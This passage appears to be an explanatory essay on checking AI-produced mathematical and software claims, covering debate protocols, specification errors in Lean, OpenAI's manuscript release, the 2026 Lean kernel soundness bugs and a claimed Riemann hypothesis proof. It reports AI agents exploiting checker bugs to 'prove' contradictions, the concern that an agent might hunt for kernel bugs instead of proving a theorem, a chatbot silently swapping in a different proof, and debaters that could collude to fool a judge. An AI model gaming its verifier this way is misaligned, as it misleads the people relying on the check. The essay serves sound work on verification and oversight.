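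*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one for each question. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a claim, and she lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob checks one paper from her list at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

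If Alice has to support each paper with another argument of the same kind, and so on for five levels, Bob's chance of catching her in one run is at least about 1 in 1,000. Around 4,700 runs would give him a 99% chance. That takes many human judgements, but far fewer than checking the full tree of about 9.5 billion subclaims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

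The guarantee covers every strategy Alice could use, but only if Bob attacks her honestly and competently, so Bob is part of the trusted base. If both debaters have learned the same mistake, or Bob gains by letting Alice win, the judge may never hear the objection.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second model, Bob, and let the verifier question a single model. They cite a proof that this fails for some computations that rely on human answers, because changing any one answer might change the result. One of their protocols therefore requires the result to be robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong, so spot checks can be enough. Robustness may be a bad assumption for a legal contract, since one harmful clause can matter more than a thousand harmless ones.

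Experiments with real models support debate less strongly than the theorems might suggest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) observes that most positive results on debate come from tests in which the judge could not see the reference material. This gives debate an advantage it would lose if the judge could look up the answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of debate should also cover learning. An honest debater may have a winning strategy for every problem in PSPACE, but training still has to find it.

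### Which claims have short certificates

A claim that something exists often has a short certificate, which is the thing itself. For example, an input that breaks a program proves that such an input exists. It is usually harder to certify that something doesn't exist, as with the introduction's claim that "this program has no security flaw."

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published an extreme example. They asked whether we can colour each whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. We can for n = 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours proves it. Their proof that this is impossible for n = 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

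Some claims that something does not exist do have short certificates. An odd cycle proves that the five exams have no timetable, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate based on the factors of the number just below it. In each case, someone had to find a theorem that replaces a search through all the possibilities. Most complexity theorists expect that some kinds of claim have no such theorem, but nobody has proved this.

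The same difference appears in model checkers, which test whether a program can ever break a stated rule. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) notes that when a program fails, most of these tools output a run that breaks the rule, which it calls a "certificate of badness." When the program passes, they normally output no certificate, but the paper shows how to generate a proof with some extra effort. *iSMC* (2026) uses an interactive proof for the same purpose. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) uses questioning to check proofs that a logical formula has no solution, the form that many such results take.

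Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a more basic limit. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether some input would make it output a password. The same is true of any other property of what programs output, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The theorem also rules out a sound and complete system of certificates for the password rule. If every safe program had a certificate, a computer could try possible certificates while running the program on more inputs and for longer. It would eventually find either a valid certificate or a leaked password, and so could decide whether any program is safe. Any sound system must therefore leave some safe programs without a certificate.

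Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or checking someone else's proof. A recipient can refuse every program that arrives without a proof, and a programmer whose program is safe but hard to prove safe can often rewrite it more simply. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. With fixed memory, a computer could in principle examine every state a program might reach, but even 1,000 bits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

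Nobody can supply a proof for some claims, such as broad safety claims about large models. Inspecting the weights cannot always replace a proof, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some hidden defects in trained models are provably undetectable by any feasible inspection.

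## Whether the statement checked is the claim that was made

A sound check shows that a specification holds, but readers usually want to know whether a claim is true. Somebody has to translate the claim into a specification before any check can run. In the introduction's factoring example, the specification left out the words "greater than 1", so a producer could pass off a prime as composite with a correct multiplication.

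*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes two gaps where an error can go undetected. The translation gap is between the claim in its author's words and the specification given to the tool. The checking gap is between that specification and the tool's verdict. A sound kernel closes the checking gap because it accepts a proof only if the specification follows from the axioms, the statements a proof may assume. It can't close the translation gap because it never receives the claim in words.

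An accepted proof establishes the claim only if the specification implies the claim. The specification can be stronger than the claim. For example, a proof that infinitely many primes end in 7 also establishes that there are infinitely many primes. But if the specification is weaker than the claim, or about something else, the claim remains unproven even if the kernel checks the proof correctly.

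### Misstated theorems

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, includes a Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim about powers that Fermat wrote in his margin:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a definition, because a false statement is still meaningful. The mistake does little harm, since a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof, and the author would eventually find out why. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 corrects the statement.

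A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Whether any odd number is perfect is one of the oldest open problems in mathematics. Suppose a model tries to prove that no odd number greater than 1 is perfect, but its definition of "perfect" leaves out the words "other than itself." The divisors of any number n greater than 1 include 1 and n, so they add up to at least n + 1. No number greater than 1 can then be perfect, and the theorem can be proved in a few lines. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and someone who saw only the theorem's name and the verdict would think the model had solved the open problem.

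Two quick tests would expose the faulty definition. A reader could ask for a proof that 6 is perfect, which the model couldn't supply. They could also run what Eigner and colleagues call a perturbation test, changing one part of the statement and running the check again. If the reader deletes the word "odd," the proof still works, although the statement should now be false, since 6 is perfect.

Lean's conventions can also make a statement easier to prove than it looks. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0, sets r = 1/(n + 1) = 1, and accepts a proof that (r +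 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though the number r described in the original text doesn't exist.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the number it describes exists. This problem is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. They conclude that no AI system can translate all mathematical text faithfully. As with Rice's theorem, a translator could still avoid the error by refusing any text without a proof that the number exists. In practice, simpler slips may matter more. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a translator might write "prime" instead of "odd" in the statement that there are infinitely many odd numbers. Both statements are true, so Lean would accept a proof of either.

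### When the theorem is right but the written proof is unchecked

A Lean proof can support a paper's theorem without supporting the paper's argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a correct theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to turn the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the proof Lean accepted was not the one the user wrote.

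The same thing can happen in a long paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a written proof and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation with a given input function. In the paper's version, controlling the first m derivatives of the solution requires controlling the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found that Lean had checked a different estimate from the one in the paper, proved by a different argument.

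The Lean lemmas were still strong enough to prove the main theorem in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, though not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, but anyone who wants to use the paper's m + 4 estimate in their own work has to check it separately.

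### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. In his Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these (13%), the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who had heard only that the papers came "with Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

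Buzzard also writes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. That would be about 325 of the 722 papers, whereas 290 is only 40%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports a third figure from OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results. Buzzard doesn't explain the difference, but the counts could all be right if some related papers share a Lean theorem, or if people counted on different dates while OpenAI was adding more code. If each of the 290 theorems belongs to a different paper, the code covers the main theorem in about 252 papers, or 35% of the release.

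OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the papers that had it. All three withdrawals resulted from a single mistake, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so even if Lean made no difference, the mistake would probably have been in a paper without it.

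*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the written and formal versions in the release differ "in subtle or significant ways." Buzzard says he has no reason to expect the remaining comparisons to fail, but nobody has yet made them systematically.

### How much a reader has to read

Defining a perfect number takes one line of code, but stating some mathematical claims takes thousands. Buzzard's Xena post gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A proposed Lean statement of it depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions.

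His other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem states that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. An expert checking 50 lines an hour would need nearly three working weeks to read them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

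Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning makes sense for a theorem of this form, although it sounds circular. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group, the Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could pass a sound kernel. An accepted proof therefore rules out any mistake that leaves a group off the list.

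The proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally matched every group, the theorem would be trivially true. A mistake in the definition of "simple" that excluded the difficult groups would also make the proof easier. How much we can learn from the proof therefore depends on which mistakes are likely. Suppose a statement has an 80% chance of being right before anyone tries to prove it, and the system proves right statements half the time and statements that are too weak every time.

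| Share of wrong statements that are too weak | Chance that the statement is right, given a proof |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 80% | 71% |

With the 80% figure, a successful proof should make the reader less confident. That could happen if a system can revise its definitions whenever a proof fails, because it will tend to discard false statements and keep easily proved ones. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that this happened with the classification. A reader can guard against it by asking for further proofs about the definitions, such as that each group on the list is simple and that the Monster has its known size of about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

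The proposed Hodge statement comes without a proof, so this kind of evidence isn't available for it. People have to read the definitions or test them by proving known facts about them.

### Comparing with a statement that someone else wrote

One way to stop a producer from changing the statement is to have someone else write it first in a challenge file. This file contains the theorem and any definitions it needs, with the word `sorry` in place of the proof. The producer submits a solution, and a tool called Comparator checks that it proves the same theorem with the same definitions, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. If the challenge file defined perfect numbers correctly, Comparator would reject the few-line proof about odd perfect numbers because that proof uses a different definition.

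People then have to read only the challenge file, and they can do so before anyone has a proof to defend. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, wanted such files for many open problems but warned that they could contain mistakes too. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer thought people had already thoroughly scrutinized Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Timothy Chow added that famous conjectures are much easier to handle than an arbitrary lemma in a preprint, where an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the text. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review new problem statements and Comparator checks the solutions.

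Comparator helps much less if the producer also writes the challenge file and nobody else reads it. In OpenAI's October release, the Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder of Comparator challenges. Running Comparator on it could confirm Corollary 5.4 but not the conjecture. Even so, such files can save a lot of reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about an earlier OpenAI release, notes that readers had 12 formal statements to compare instead of 249 pages.

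Some problems also require the producer to fill in part of the statement. In an example from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), the model has to determine whether a certain quantity is greater than zero and prove its answer. The theorem has the form "(answer) if and only if the quantity is greater than zero." Unless someone requires the answer to be a plain "true" or "false," the model could fill in "the quantity is greater than zero" and prove that the statement is equivalent to itself.

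### Older objections to program verification

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs could not support programs in the way they support theorems. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. Nobody would do this with the long and tedious proof of a program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED."

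The usual reply is that people don't need to read the proof, because a kernel checks line 20,000 as thoroughly as line 1. Later experience with CompCert supports this. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, and most of it has a machine-checked proof. In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported testing it with random programs for about six processor-years. They found that it sometimes produced wrong code, but only because of parts that the proof didn't cover. In the other compilers they tested, they found errors in the stages that CompCert's proof covers.

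De Millo and colleagues also objected that people's requirements for a program begin as informal ideas, so the step from those ideas to a formal specification must itself be informal. No kernel can check that step. The social process they described still matters here. Mathematicians trust Mathlib's definitions partly because many people have read them and used them in other proofs. A new AI-generated library doesn't have that history and may never get it. Avigad and colleagues report that the sphere-packing team found it easier to throw away the AI-generated code and start again than to clean it up.

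James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can cover a program as an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show how a physical process will behave. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in 1989 that this is true of all applied mathematics, since a proof concerns a model and people have to judge separately how well the model fits. Fetzer's objection matters a great deal for the warehouse robot on an oily floor, but much less for a theorem about perfect numbers, which isn't a claim about a machine. For the theorem, the computer only has to run the kernel correctly, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun it on another computer.

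### Whether a model may write the specification

A model can write the specification as long as someone else reads it. A reader can spot the words missing from the faulty definition of "perfect" without knowing who wrote it. If nobody reads the specification, accepting the claim means trusting that the model translated it correctly, even if the kernel has checked every step of the proof.

Having other models do the reading has worked badly in at least one large project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the Lean statements meant the same thing as the originals. Meta claimed in its paper to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find any without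 a fatal error.

If two AI systems were unlikely to make the same mistake, their agreement would be some evidence that a translation is faithful, though the studies of shared errors suggest that it would often be weak. Eigner and colleagues say that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of this, because they may all misread the claim in the same way, but that seems too strong. A second system is more useful if it writes its own specification without seeing the first. Someone can then ask for a proof that the two specifications are equivalent, which the kernel can check. If nobody can find a proof, the definitions that differ are a good place to start reading.

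Sometimes a claim is ambiguous, and only the person who made it can say what it meant. Eigner and colleagues gave their system the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant to be exact but true if it is rounded to two decimal places. The system tested both versions instead of choosing the one that was easier to confirm, and Lean accepted proofs that the exact version is false and the rounded version is true. Eigner and colleagues demonstrated their method on only two short claims and haven't measured how often it catches mistranslations. The same model also wrote the code for all three mathematical tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time.

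For a Lean proof, a person still has to read:

- the final theorem, including all of its assumptions
- every definition it depends on that people haven't already reviewed, as they have in Mathlib
- how Lean handles special cases that affect the statement, such as 0 and empty sets
- the list of axioms that the proof uses

People checking the statement can skip the proof and any lemmas or definitions that appear only in it. That leaves a few lines to read for the theorem about odd perfect numbers and about 5,600 for the classification of finite simple groups.

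Most people can't read Lean, so they have to rely on someone who can. They are relying on testimony again, but it doesn't have to come from the producer. Several experts with no stake in the result can read the same statement, and any expert who finds a mistake can point to the line.

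## Who checks the checker, and the Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026

Even when experts have read a formal statement and found no errors, a reader still depends on the kernel, the program that checks the proof. If the kernel has a bug, it may accept an invalid proof. The reader could check the kernel with a second program, but that program may have bugs too, and so on without end. Verification can therefore seem only to move the reader's trust from the model to the kernel.

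As with the four-colour proof in Coq, a reader can rely on the kernel and computer that check the proof without trusting its producer. The model's trustworthiness matters only if it helped build the checker or if its proof exploits a bug in the checker. Both became practical concerns in 2026.

### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that reading a program's source code may not be enough. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need the old version to build the new one. Thompson described this attack:

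1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One inserts a secret password whenever the compiler translates the login program. The other inserts both pieces whenever the compiler translates its own source.
2. The attacker compiles this source once, which produces a tampered compiler.
3. The attacker removes both pieces from the source.

Anyone who reads the source now finds nothing wrong, but compiling it with the tampered compiler produces another tampered compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

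Taken literally, this would rule out a kernel that people have read line by line, because they didn't write the compiler that translated it. In 2005 David Wheeler published a defence called diverse double-compiling. To test a suspect compiler, A, someone translates A's source with an unrelated compiler, B, and then uses the result to translate A's source again. If nobody has tampered with A and it always gives the same output for the same source, this second result will match A byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's attack, the two will differ unless B contains a matching one. B can have other faults.

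### A checker small enough to read

In the late 1960s, well before Thompson's lecture, the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began to develop Automath, one of the first languages for writing proofs that a computer could check. He thought a sceptic should be able to check such proofs with a program small enough to inspect or write themselves. Henk Barendregt later named this the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets it if it produces complete proofs that a small, simple program can check on its own, however complicated the rest of the software is.

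Many people have written checkers for Lean proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 programs in the Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of these checkers. Someone who distrusts one can run another, on a different machine and with a different compiler.

Even a small checker leaves some things that must be trusted. For a Lean proof, these are the logic, the axioms, the kernel, the software that compiles and runs the kernel, and the hardware.

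Lean's logic is a set of rules called a type theory. If the rules contradicted each other, a proof could follow them all and still reach a false conclusion. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner as reassurance. Werner showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory, with added axioms that certain very large sets exist. A contradiction in that logic would therefore produce one in the set theory. Nobody can avoid such assumptions, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

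Most mathematics in Lean adds three axioms to the rules. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof choose a member of any nonempty collection. The third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4. A producer can add more axioms, including the theorem it is supposed to prove, so readers have to check which axioms a proof uses.

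The kernel must apply the rules correctly, and the compiler must translate the kernel correctly. Other software the kernel uses, such as a library for arithmetic with large numbers, must also work, and the processor must carry out the instructions correctly. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician computing with prime numbers, found that Intel's Pentium chip made errors in division. For example, it gave 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Checking a proof again on a different kind of processor protects against this kind of fault, but not against a bug in the kernel.

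### The kernel bugs of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, accepted the disproof only because of bugs in both programs.

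skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces much of Leonardo de Moura's account of what went wrong. Lean users can define a new type of object by listing the ways to build one. For instance, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. Because trees appear inside lists here, the kernel builds a simplified helper type to handle the definition. If the original type had a parameter that its definition never used, the helper type left it out, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. By putting something meaningless in that position, an author could get the kernel to accept a contradiction. In logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who exploited the bug could "prove" whatever they liked.

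Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a fix an hour later. De Moura described the bug as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The part of Lean that normally reads an author's code would have caught the meaningless term, so an exploit had to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Kumar's file got past nanoda because of a separate bug. Nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but it failed to check a name elsewhere, and the file filled the spot Lean missed with something that nanoda's bug let through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

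This was one of several such bugs that summer. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found another in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that one, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to interfere. Checking an exported copy of the proof with Comparator, the tool that compares a proof's theorem with a challenge file, avoids that problem. However, this check did not help against Kumar's bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists one more bug that could still affect an exported proof, along with several that could not.

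In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find a subtler fault. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions mean the same thing, and its test sometimes misses a match. To save time, it stored earlier matches and combined them, so if a matched b and b matched c, it treated a and c as a match. This is correct for true equality, but with this test the kernel could reject a pair of expressions and later accept the same pair. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to write two different proofs of a contradiction.

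The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fix for this and for other faults, some outside the kernel's code. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow a counter that tracks whether data is still in use, then use the resulting corruption to produce a false proof. Old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, could also give wrong results in rare cases.

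| Fault | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused parameters left unchecked | Affected | Not affected | Affected |
| Wrong test for whether an expression is a statement | Affected | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Combined matches | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |
| Overflowing memory counter | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |

Mario Carneiro's Lean4lean, a third checker, shared the first fault because he had copied that part of its design from Lean's kernel. According to Hindustan Times, a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. The table gives reason for more caution, as do the earlier experiments in which separately written programs made the same mistakes. Still, no single fault affected all three checkers in either of the first two cases, and a proof that exploits several faults must combine them in one file, as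 Kumar's did.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that proof assistants other than Lean, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs. Faults can also occur between the kernel and the user's screen. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical few-line proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The cause was a bug in the function that extracts parts of a text, which the company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

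Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Kumar's bug, attributes the spike in reports to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. People also began to worry that an agent might look for a kernel bug instead of proving a hard theorem. Breitner considered this theoretical because he had not seen an agent try it unless explicitly asked. But Kumar's file and the OpenAI exploits show that models can do it when asked, so a reader who wants a guarantee that holds no matter who or what produced the proof has to allow for it.

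### Verified and verifying checkers

Fixing bugs one at a time doesn't show how many remain. Breitner thought the real solution was a verified checker, one with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He also considered a verifying checker, which has no such general proof but justifies every step of each run in a simpler logic.

Suppose a program simplifies arithmetic and turns 2 × (3 + 4) into 14. If it is verified, somebody has proved once that it never changes an expression's value. If it is verifying, it writes out a justification with each answer, such as 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 6 + 8 = 14. A bug in the verifying program may produce a wrong answer, but that answer will lack a valid justification, so a much simpler program can reject it. Certifying algorithms use the same idea.

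Carneiro's lean4lean was the established attempt at a verified checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports correctness proofs for parts of the kernel, and the work had already exposed one soundness bug. But the underlying theory was still unfinished in the summer of 2026, so on 30 July Breitner asked Claude to help him build a verifying checker, starting from nanoda's code.

He planned to give every Lean expression a meaning as a set. Whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, it would prove that the two stood for the same set. Whenever it determined that an object belonged to a type, it would prove that the object's set was a member of the type's set. A bug in the checker would then show up as a step without a proof.

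After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. It had to build and carry around large statements about sets and run extra tests just to get the facts its proofs needed. Breitner called this extra work a "certification tax" and abandoned the approach.

A by-product of the project was a tool that rebuilds any of Lean's complicated type definitions from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version follows the expected rules. The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits. Breitner regards it as a crucial step towards con-leche, the verified checker he completed shortly before the Riemann hypothesis proof appeared.

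Con-leche's correctness proof assumes that set theory is sound. It covers both mistakes in the checker's program and a possible contradiction in Lean's logic. But con-leche is itself a Lean program, and the proof doesn't cover the compiler, the memory or the processor. Somebody also has to read the theorem about con-leche and check its proof with another checker. So the regress remains, but a bug in that other checker would now do harm only if it hid a real flaw in con-leche and someone's false proof then exploited that flaw.

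### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any large limit stays very close to a known estimate, and thousands of published results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis are true.

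On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. For comparison, Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres in three dimensions, at 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis runs from 6 October to 16 November.

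The announcement came one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge called the cynical reading of that timing false. A reader who has to trust the producer would need to judge Anthropic's motives, but those motives don't affect whether a kernel accepts the file.

### The four criteria

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified on 21 November that the proof met four criteria: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Kevin Buzzard had published these criteria in his Xena post eight days before Alpöge's release.

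Alpöge took the statement of the Riemann hypothesis from Mathlib rather than writing it himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described that definition. In words, if s is a complex number where the zeta function is zero, and s is neither one of −2, −4, −6 and so on nor equal to 1, then its real part is 1/2. At 1, the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition and the definitions it uses.

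A reader who still doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function has another option. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n)

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with earlier Lean work to derive this inequality. Its statement needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant, so it is easier to read than a statement about complex zeros. Someone who accepts Robin's published theorem can get from there to the hypothesis without using Mathlib's zeta function.

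Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. A sandboxed build with no network access also produced it. One of the compiled files differed slightly from build to build, but this did not change the proof.

Most of the checkers read the export, a 61.6 GB file that lists every definition and proof step and contains no code to run. Lean source code can include programs that run during compilation and interfere with the kernel, as in the bug that Hulin found. A checker that reads only the export never runs those programs. Even if malicious code affected how the export was produced, a sound checker will reject an export that doesn't prove the theorem.

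To check that the proof establishes the right theorem, volunteers wrote a challenge file that states the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate function in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The library also proves four other theorems, including a generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a wider family of functions, which these theorems do not cover.

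**Validity.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the checks. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had recorded these results:

| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, through leanchecker | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
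| con-leche, current version | Full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Full export | Declined |
| lean4lean, version supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | – | Could not read the older core library |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Full export | Still running |

Lean4lean at first stopped on five files because they needed more steps than its default limit allowed, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron, another verified checker, declined the export because they did not support one kind of type in it. A sound checker may decline a proof it can't handle without having found an error in it. If a developer extends a checker to read a particular proof, people might suspect them of loosening the rules. A verified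 checker offers some protection, because the extended version needs a correctness proof too. The communities' statement lists con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof by the next day.

The sources disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had checked the export. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November neither Lean's default kernel nor the paranoid one had finished checking the export, and that Comparator had not finished its kernel stages. The statement may refer to someone else's run or to the leanchecker run, which used the official kernel on the compiled files. By that morning Comparator had finished a full run on Robin's inequality. That proof depends on the Riemann hypothesis, so Lean's kernel probably checked Alpöge's proof during the run as well. Maier knew of no check that had rejected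 Alpöge's proof.

All these versions date from after the summer's fixes. Lean 4.33.1, which compiled the library, still had the text-handling fault that Trail of Bits reported. However, Sutherland built con-leche with a later, patched version, and nanoda does not run on Lean. Some of Alpöge's code skips the tests Lean normally runs before a proof reaches the kernel. Those tests would have caught Kumar's exploit, so more depends on the kernels here than in a typical proof.

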